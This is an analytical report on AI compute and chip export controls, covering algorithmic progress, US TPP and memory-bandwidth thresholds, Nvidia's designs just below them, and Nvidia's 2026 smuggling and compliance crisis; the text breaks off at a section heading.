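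The shift towards reinforcement learning in training favours scattered computers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and developers adjust it to favour the successful ones. Most of the computing goes into making the attempts, which separate machines can do without exchanging results at every step. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 participating machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model in this way. But the company ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, which suggests that scattered machines were still less convenient.

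Large companies may also spread training over several sites, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would help a company find enough electricity, but it would use the same data-centre chips, so the chip suppliers' position would not change.

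### Algorithmic progress

Ordinary equipment can gain a capability when hardware improves or when newer models need less compute to do the same things. Developers reduce the compute needed by improving model design, data and training methods. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually measure it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

Estimates of that factor range from about 3 to 60. The time a larger fall takes follows from the annual factor:

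years = log(total fall) ÷ log(annual factor)

| Annual factor | Years to a 100-fold fall | Years to a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a project with 1,000 chips could train an equally capable one about four years from now at the lowest rate, and little more than one year from now at the highest. The last column is relevant to training over the internet, because the largest such runs in 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Even if those networks stopped growing, they could match the frontier models of 2025 1.7 to 6.3 years later, not counting losses from slow links.

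Cheaper hardware adds comparatively little. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, which is growth of only about 30% a year.

### Why the estimates differ

The lowest figure, about 3, comes from models trained between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers have since made large gains in the later stages of training, especially by using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Epoch AI finds a factor of about 6 with a method that separates the effects of better software and more training compute.

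The highest figures come from models released between 2023 and 2025. They are calculated by choosing a score on a set of tests, finding each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitting a line through those models. Repeating this for different scores gives a median of 16 and a weighted average of about 60. But the results for individual scores range from 2 to 30,000, so the average depends heavily on the weighting. The method also selects the models with the lowest compute estimates, and some of those estimates are probably errors.

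The high figures also reflect compute that is left out of the calculation or moved from training to use, as two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and surpassed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation, and the calculation leaves out the compute that went into those. The newer model also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it costs more to run on the same tests despite being smaller.

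*The Price of Progress* (2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring what it costs to run a model on a test, including all the text the model generates. The price of reaching a given score fell between fivefold and tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the remaining improvement was about threefold a year.

Test scores can also exaggerate progress, because developers prepare newer models for well-known tests. The high estimates therefore seem a fair guide to how quickly a developer can match an older model's scores by learning from stronger models. For a developer without stronger models to learn from, a factor between 3 and 6 seems more likely.

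### Why efficiency also helps the largest owners

More efficient methods do not necessarily close the gap between small and large developers. Suppose one company has 100,000 chips, a small laboratory has 100, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient. The laboratory can now train a model that used to take 1,000 chips, but the company can train one that would have taken a million. The company still has a thousand times as much effective compute, and the laboratory cannot match its best model. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the laboratory would need almost four years to reach the company's original level, and the company would have advanced further by then.

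Efficiency gains have not led frontier developers to buy fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

This argument holds only if a new method works equally well at every scale and everyone learns of it. If a large company keeps a method secret, its lead grows. Distillation narrows the lead, because it lets followers benefit from compute the leader paid for.

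Chip shortages would not necessarily stop small groups from finding new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. But he counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. The compute used to develop the innovations also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware needs keep rising as they have, the typical innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, and small groups will find it harder to contribute.

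The value of denying someone chips therefore depends on the purpose. It can help a government keep its own companies ahead for as long as the gap in compute lasts, but it only delays others from gaining a particular capability. A model can be dangerous without being the best in the world. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an example from October 2026, in which GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

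### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on one RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model released that July scored 53 on a combined index of AI tests, while OpenAI's o1, released the previous December, scored 52. The frontier had reached 68 by July. Epoch AI warned that the true lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

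More recent figures cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, of any size. The largest do not fit on a gaming card, so the lag for a single card must be at least as long. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. In October it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private tests are probably the better guide to ordinary use, which would put the lag for a single gaming card at around a year or more.

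Being able to run such a model does not mean being able to make one. Companies with large data centres train most of the models that people run on gaming cards, and they use extra compute to make small models more capable. Epoch AI finds that recent open-weight models were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as would make the most efficient use of training compute. If those companies stopped publishing their models, owners of gaming cards could keep the ones they had but would depend on much smaller projects for new ones.

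## What happens to control thresholds when chip designs change

Export rules have to separate data-centre chips from other hardware. American regulators do this mainly with numerical limits on performance, because a list of product names would go out of date whenever a company released a new chip. But each limit covers only certain properties, so a designer can reduce those and leave the others unchanged. Nvidia did this after the 2022 rules and again after the 2023 rules, and both times regulators took more than a year to respond.

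### How American rules define an AI chip

The definition is in category 3A090 of the US Commerce Control List. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), for which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the step neural networks repeat most. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Data sheet speeds already include that doubling, so an exporter can simply multiply the listed speed by the length of the numbers in bits. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

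If a chip can work with several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The rule excludes the "sparse" speeds on many data sheets, which are twice as high because the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. A chip falls under the strictest part of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Another part covers weaker data-centre chips if their TPP is at least 2,400 and their density at least 1.6, or if their TPP is at least 1,600 and their density at least 3.2.

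The Bureau of Industry and Security added density to its chip thresholds in 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut the A100's design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496 but the same density as the whole chip, about 6.0, so the strictest part of the rule would still apply. A quarter of an A100, with a TPP of 1,248, would fall below the thresholds, but the buyer would need four times as many chips and fast links between them.

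The table applies both measures to Nvidia's published specifications.

| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 990 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area (square millimetres) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 2,039 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
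| Link to other chips (GB per second) | 600 | 900 | 900 |

The A100 is only 4% above the 4,800 TPP threshold and 2% above the density threshold of 5.92, so regulators seem to have set both around this one chip from 2020. The H100 has more than three times the permitted TPP. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, is just under the 2,400 TPP threshold. It needed a die of at least 740 square millimetres to stay under the density limit of 3.2, so Nvidia used as much silicon as in an H100 for a chip with 15% of the H100's TPP.

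### From the A800 to the H20

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered a chip only if it had both what is now called a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 GB per second, exactly the A100's speed. Nvidia kept the processing performance of the A100 and H100 but slowed their links to 400 GB per second, and named the modified chips the A800 and H800. It could legally sell both to China.

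The rule's mistake was to exempt chips with slow links, no matter how much arithmetic they could do. Chips with slower links take longer to exchange results, but they still calculate at full speed between exchanges. The Bureau acknowledged in 2023 that chips outside its first definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its revision dropped the link test, so that a high enough TPP alone would subject a chip to controls. The revision took effect on 17 November 2023, thirteen months after the first rule.

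When companies complained that the 2022 rule had come without warning, the Bureau answered that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Sales of the A800 and H800 gave those buyers about a year to stockpile chips.

Under the revised 2023 rule, which did not limit memory, Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance but kept the fast links between chips. It also gave the H20 more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100.

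Washington's first response covered memory only as a separate part. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to category 3A090, with a limit of 2 GB per second for each square millimetre of the stack. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) notes that this limit was meant to cover every HBM stack then in production. The definition applies to any memory above the limit, whatever industry standard it follows, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by inventing a new type. But it excludes memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company that could no longer import HBM stacks could still import an H20 processor with 96 GB of HBM attached.

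On 9 April 2025, nearly seventeen months after the 2023 revision took effect, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Intel reportedly told its customers the limits, which TrendForce (2025) lists as 1,400 GB per second for memory, 1,100 for input and output, and 1,700 for both together. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the memory limit. Nvidia had still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April.

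Nvidia has also made gaming cards that fall just below the limits. Category 3A090 exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. At 16 bits, the RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 3,400, but it is so much faster at 4-bit arithmetic that its highest TPP is about 6,700. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 5090 D, whose advertised speed gives it a TPP of 4,750. In August 2025 it released another version with a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB per second, just below the reported limit of 1,400.

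The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a limit on the memory bandwidth of complete chips. Since January 2026, officials have considered licences for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. These limits again closely fit existing products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives Nvidia's H200 a TPP of 15,832 and AMD's MI325X a TPP of 20,800, which is 1% below the limit.

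### Why running a model depends on memory

TPP measures arithmetic, which is usually the main limit on training. The Bureau described the 2023 revision as a way to control chips for AI training. When a chip generates text for one user, memory bandwidth is usually the limit instead, because the chip must read the whole model from memory for every token.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. An H100 reads 3,350 GB per second from memory, so it can read the whole model 48 times a second. An H20 can read it 57 times. Each token requires one full read, so the H20 can write up to 57 tokens a second for one user, about 20% faster than the H100 despite having 15% of its TPP. This uses only a small share of the H20's arithmetic capacity. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion, and at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second the H20 could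 do the arithmetic for more than 2,100 tokens a second.

The H100 can overtake the H20 when many requests share each reading of the model's parameters. With 10 requests, the upper limit is about 570 tokens a second for the H20 and 480 for the H100. With 100 requests, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit of about 2,100 tokens a second, while the H100 could in principle produce 4,800. The H100 moves ahead at about 44 requests. This calculation leaves out the memory that each conversation takes up. Including it would favour the H20, which has 26 GB left after loading the model, while the H100 has 10 GB. The calculation also leaves out the processing of the user's question. The H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast at this, because a chip can process all the words of a question together and is limited by arithmetic.

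TPP is therefore a poor guide to how well a chip generates text for a few users, a better one for a large service, and a good one for most training. However, the boundary between generating text and training has become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a developer could use H20s to generate the model's attempts at a problem and keep its few faster chips for updating the model.

American rules now target both training and running AI models, but they still rely heavily on TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers overseas data centres that Chinese companies could use for the "training or running" of advanced models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is required when a data centre provides these companies with chips whose combined TPP exceeds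 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. The A100s would have nearly twice the total memory bandwidth, so the same limit allows quite different capacities for generating text.

### Designs that fit the definitions badly

The most important gap in the memory limits involves chips already on the market. The January 2026 rule counts only the bandwidth between a chip and its DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM and gaming cards. Some chips instead keep a model's parameters in SRAM, a faster but much bulkier memory on the processor die, and the rule doesn't count that memory's bandwidth.

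Nvidia announced such a chip, the Groq 3 LPU, in March 2026, after its deal with the start-up Groq. 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) reports that Samsung makes the chip and that Nvidia planned to ship it from the third quarter of 2026. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) attributes the design to the memory bottleneck in generating text. According to Noqta's *NVIDIA Unveils Groq 3 LPU at GTC 2026* (2026), the chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150,000 GB per second, about seven times that of the HBM on Nvidia's Rubin chip. None of that bandwidth counts towards the 6,500 limit. However, a 70 GB model would need 140 of these chips, so the limits on links between chips might still matter.

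Other parts of the rules would probably catch many SRAM chips. Groq's first chip performed 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 6,000. The Standard's *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market* reported in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia was preparing a Groq chip for China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the story "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). So there is no confirmed case of a company using this gap.

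Adding SRAM to the bandwidth limit would not separate AI chips from others, because every modern processor has some very fast memory on the die. Limiting the amount of SRAM would not work either, since some of AMD's ordinary server processors carry more than 1 GB, twice as much as the Groq 3. Regulators would probably have to combine SRAM capacity and bandwidth with TPP to close the gap.

The check at the factory has a similar weakness. Under the 2025 rules, foundries and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest part of 3A090 unless they can show otherwise. One way is to show that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The schedule is sensible because regulators don't have to write a new rule each time ordinary chips gain transistors. But the first Groq chip, which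 had 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM, would have passed this check even though its TPP was well above 4,800. The November 2026 rule allows fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer is headquartered.

Cerebras's wafer-scale processors are also on sale. The WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres, 56 times the area of an A100. Even with a tenth of the A100's performance density, it would have a TPP of about 28,000, so the main definition easily covers it. However, its 44 GB of memory is all SRAM, and an agreement that counted chips instead of computing power would treat one wafer as equal to one GPU.

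TPP can understate the performance of chips that use very low-precision arithmetic. Multiplying by bit length is meant to make speeds at different precisions comparable, and this works for the A100, which is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 and so has the same TPP at both. But if a model performs equally well with 4-bit numbers, a chip that does 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second can do the model's arithmetic more than three times as fast as one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The faster chip has a TPP of 4,000, and the slower one has a TPP of 4,800. In 2025 Microsoft researchers released a small language model whose parameters take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Such a model needs hardly any multiplication, and a chip built only to add and subtract could run it with a very low TPP.

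Optical and analogue processors, which calculate with light or with varying electrical currents, are mostly still prototypes. The American company Lightmatter described an optical processor in 2025 that performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 1,050. An analogue chip that IBM presented in 2023 performed about 63 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 500. Both are below every threshold in 3A090, so for now their design hardly matters to regulators.

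If processors that compute with light or analogue currents became much faster, the current rule might not cover them. Category 3A090 applies to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", and a company could argue that these processors have none. The performance density threshold wouldn't work either, because it divides performance by die area and counts only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in advanced chips. A chip made entirely with older, flat transistors has no area to count.

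### The hardware lottery

Whether such designs leave the laboratory depends partly on which AI methods people use. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a machine-learning researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but the processors of the time did little work in parallel. Neural networks became dominant only around 2012, when researchers began using GPUs, which companies had developed for video games.

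Methods that win then become harder to displace, because chip designers build for the methods customers already use, and researchers choose methods that run well on those chips. Hooker mentions capsule networks, an alternative kind of neural network whose operations ran poorly on GPUs and TPUs. A researcher who wants to pursue such a method must either accept slow experiments or persuade someone to spend years and tens of millions of dollars on a new chip.

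This lock-in is useful to regulators. As long as nearly all large models depend on multiplying big tables of numbers, a new chip must do that well to find customers, and TPP will measure something that matters. The Groq and Cerebras chips use a different memory design but still run the same kinds of model. Developers would first have to train large models for a chip that only added and subtracted, and they have little reason to do so while they can buy GPUs.

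Developers who cannot buy the best GPUs have more reason to change their methods. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, the chips with slowed links. Its engineers later wrote that they avoided a common training technique, in which chips split each calculation and constantly exchange partial results, because of those links. The 2022 rule thus led a leading Chinese developer to a training method that depended less on the property the rule restricted. Limits on memory bandwidth could have the same effect. Over several years, chips and methods in China could develop together in ways that American definitions describe poorly, though so far DeepSeek's models still rely on ordinary matrix arithmetic.

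### Whether imperfect thresholds are good enough

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that governments keep using compute thresholds because they are easy to enforce. Export-control agencies already write numerical limits and license shipments, and officials can count and inspect chips, but they cannot inspect a buyer's intentions. Gupta and Reddie warn that regulators may gradually focus on computing power instead of the harm the rules were meant to prevent. Companies then design to stay under the threshold, and systems below it can still be dangerous.

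In Gupta and Reddie's best example, Ukraine's forces run small AI models, with only millions of parameters, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer that Gupta and Reddie describe as about 14 times less powerful than an H200. If that ratio refers to arithmetic performance, the Orin's TPP is about 1,100, too low for any line in 3A090. Gupta and Reddie also argue that without a clear definition of the harm, a government can move its thresholds for commercial reasons. US decisions give this argument some support. In April 2025 the US government treated the H20 as too powerful to export without a licence. Nine months later it was ready to consider licences for the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and more memory bandwidth. Gupta and Reddie would base controls on regular tests of what AI systems can do, and would consider data and algorithms as well as compute.

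Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities would measure the danger better than chip thresholds do, but a customs officer could not use them to decide which chips to stop. A chip has no dangerous capability until someone runs a model on it, and the same chip can run thousands of models. An export control on hardware will therefore need some technical definition of the hardware.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, defend thresholds as "always imperfect, but still feasible". As support, they note that buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling after the October 2023 revision, which they believe shows that it covered the relevant chips. They expect an international body to keep thresholds under review and countries to renegotiate them as technology changes.

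Their example is weaker than it looks. They published in April 2025, the month the US government restricted the H20, which Nvidia had legally sold in large numbers under the revised definition. The revision worked fairly well for training chips and badly for chips that run models. Still, the example supports their broader claim that governments can correct a threshold. The corrections to the AI chip rules took thirteen and seventeen months, whereas American regulators used MTOPS, the measure for supercomputers, for fourteen years before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it.

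The government could act that quickly partly because only a few companies design most of these chips. In April 2025 it could deal with most of the problem by notifying Nvidia, AMD and Intel. If there were dozens of successful designers, each sacrificing a different property to stay under the control threshold, officials would have to find each workaround before they could close it. Correcting a rule also doesn't affect chips already delivered, so even if revisions are well run, each mistake gives buyers a year or more of supply.

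These delays matter less for monitoring than for denial. An export ban that covers too many chips costs companies sales, so regulators have reason to draw it narrowly and designers to aim just below its threshold. Aarne and Petrie suggest a comparatively low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because registration is a small burden. A register that started at a TPP of 1,600, for example, would have included the A800, the H800 and the H20 from the day they went on sale.

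## Export controls that depend on one dominant seller

When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it could stop most of the trade by notifying Nvidia. A control on a product with one large seller is easy to run, but it depends on that seller's records, customer checks and willingness to cooperate. In the autumn of 2026, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and a dispute over smuggled chips tested that arrangement.

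### Records, contracts and incentives

Nvidia matters more to export controls than its share of computing power suggests. By Epoch AI's estimates, it had supplied 64% of the computing power from the five main chip designers by September 2025. Google and Amazon had supplied another 26%, but they kept most of their chips in their own data centres. Excluding those two and Huawei, Nvidia supplied 91% of the remainder (64 of 70 percentage points) and AMD supplied the rest. A foreign company that wanted to own American AI chips therefore nearly always bought Nvidia's, and Nvidia's records showed where most of those chips went first.

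One seller can also act quickly. New American rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Within about two weeks, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to press reports cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver machines already on order. Officials would have needed far longer to negotiate the same halt with four governments.

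Those reports also suggest that Nvidia does not always know who uses its chips. Many of them reach customers inside another company's servers, so Nvidia may never deal with the final user. American computer makers had the same problem in the 1990s when they sold through dealers.

Checking customers also costs the seller money. During a shortage the cost is small, because another buyer will take the chip and Nvidia loses only whatever extra the refused customer would have paid. If demand falls, a refusal can leave the chip unsold, so careful checks cost the most when the company can least afford them.

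A dominant seller also gains the most from weaker export controls. Suppose relaxing a control would bring the industry $10 billion a year in profit. A company with 90% of sales would get $9 billion. Ten equal companies would get $1 billion each, which would still pay for plenty of lobbying, though each might hope the others would lobby instead. Competition doesn't eliminate industry pressure on controls, since pressure from many computer makers shaped the export limits of the 1990s.

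Nvidia has lobbied openly, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years arguing that American technology companies should be free to compete in China (Mollman, 2026, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*).

### US policy from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| November 2023 | A revision covers more chips and extends the requirement to Chinese companies' purchases in other countries |
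| January 2025 | The diffusion rule sets up worldwide licensing |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | The government announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
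| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

The most ambitious of these measures was the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published in its last days. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips, and it added a control on the unreleased parameters of some advanced AI models. Industry and American allies protested. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later and promised a replacement, which took another eighteen months to arrive.

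The gap caused confusion about a rule, in effect since November 2023, that required companies headquartered in China to have a licence to buy controlled chips anywhere outside the United States. Quartz (2026) reported doubts about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's most advanced chips without a licence. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replied that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule and had stayed in force throughout.

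In late 2025, the US government was loosening its limits on direct chip sales to China. Trump said in December that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers there if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The government would collect $2.5 billion on $10 billion of sales, so it would lose revenue whenever it refused a licence.

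Nvidia's lobbying may have contributed to the change, but diplomacy could also explain it, because Trump had discussed chip purchases with China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit that October. The permission may have earned Nvidia little money, since its 2026 annual report still described the company as effectively shut out of China's data-centre market.

The January 2026 rule put the new policy into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the chips it covered as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", along with weaker ones, so one company's product had become the unit of American policy. The rule also relies on the seller's word. Its text in the Federal Register (2026) has the exporter certify that:

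- the United States has enough of the product;
- making chips for China will not take foundry capacity from American customers who want similar or better ones;
- the buyer has adequate security procedures;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance.

The laboratory can verify only the chip's performance. Nvidia probably knows more about the first two points than anyone in government, and it profits from the sale.

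### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

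The new rule ends much of that exemption. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so the government applies it while still collecting public comments. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, now needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A "significant" volume is more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Officials will decide each application individually.

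The requirement continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster explain that several sites count as one if their owner has networked them to share work as a single system. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

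A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted to buyers who are not permitted to have them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in these countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Countries that tolerate evasion of the rule risk import restrictions and tighter licensing of their own. The Bureau also formally repealed the diffusion rule.

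Earlier controls dealt mainly with the buyers of chips. Data centres must now also investigate who directly or indirectly owns the customers that rent from them, so enforcement will involve many more companies. Officials lose some of the convenience of dealing with a single seller unless that seller checks customers' ownership for them.

The rule leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Chips that stay in the country are not exports, so this licence requirement does not apply to them.

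Politics and allegations about diverted Nvidia chips may have affected the rule's timing. Lawyers had long expected such a rule, but the government released it less than three weeks after the allegations made headlines and shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although the Bureau normally writes such rules itself.

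### Nvidia's crisis

The allegations concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported unnamed sources' suspicions that Megaspeed was steering Nvidia chips to China. It also reported that American intelligence officials believed an executive linked to the company had been passing information to Beijing, and that Huang was the target. According to Mollman, the alleged operation sought information about American AI chips and possibly a way to make Nvidia push harder for Chinese access to them.

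China denied the spying allegations. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, and Mollman notes that no public evidence shows Huang knowingly acting for China. If the allegations are true, they point to another risk of concentration. Someone who influenced the head of Nvidia could hope to affect most of the world's trade in AI chips, as well as the American debate about controlling it. With five equal sellers, a foreign intelligence service would have had to recruit or deceive people close to several companies for similar influence.

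*AI and spies* (2026), a news timeline of these events, reports that Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 8%, or about $300 billion, after its board opened an investigation in early November. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. By early December the company had lost more than $2 trillion in value since its October peak, though chip stocks in general had also fallen sharply.

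Trump took an unusual interest in who would run Nvidia, first proposing Tim Cook, the former head of Apple. Huang returned on 23 November, eleven days after resigning, and Trump then revealed that he had spoken "directly" to the board, according to The New Indian Express' *AI and spies* (2026). He called the board's decision "correct and proper". Any official who later wants to investigate or penalise Nvidia will know that the president has publicly supported its chief executive.

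The controls did not depend on Huang personally. Washington issued its November rule while he was away. Two days after the government released the text, Nvidia announced that its board had created a committee to oversee export compliance. Nvidia said its trade compliance staff would report directly to the committee and to Kress.

On 30 November, with Huang back in charge and about to face Congress, Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool estimates location from data sent by the servers and from delays in communication with them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting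 customers' sites after delivery, to apply the new rental rule worldwide, and to support a law that would give the rule a firmer legal basis.

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that Bloomberg's reporters saw these measures as a change from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The change came quickly, and one company's decision will affect cloud providers in dozens of countries. But Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and left it optional until a scandal and a summons from Congress gave it a reason to require checks. A regulator who depended on Nvidia's goodwill therefore went about a year without a tool that already existed.

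The new requirement also starts with few of Nvidia's chips covered. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, while Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of nearly 10 million H100s by the end of 2025. Even if every GPU in the system were as powerful as two H100s, the system would cover only about 2% of that total. Neoclouds in the United States are exempt, although Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China.

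The company also plans to appoint a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, notes that the company originally planned to have the officer report to a board committee. A compliance officer whose boss is also responsible for sales may find it harder to turn away a large customer.

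Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips still reaching China?* (2026) reports that he admitted the company's chips were still being smuggled to China. Three days earlier, Nvidia's announcement had referred only to "possible smuggling and diversion". According to ABC News, lawmakers also complained that the testimony of the company's general counsel differed from Huang's. Congress had to rely on Nvidia's own account of how well the company's checks had worked.

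### How many chips have reached China

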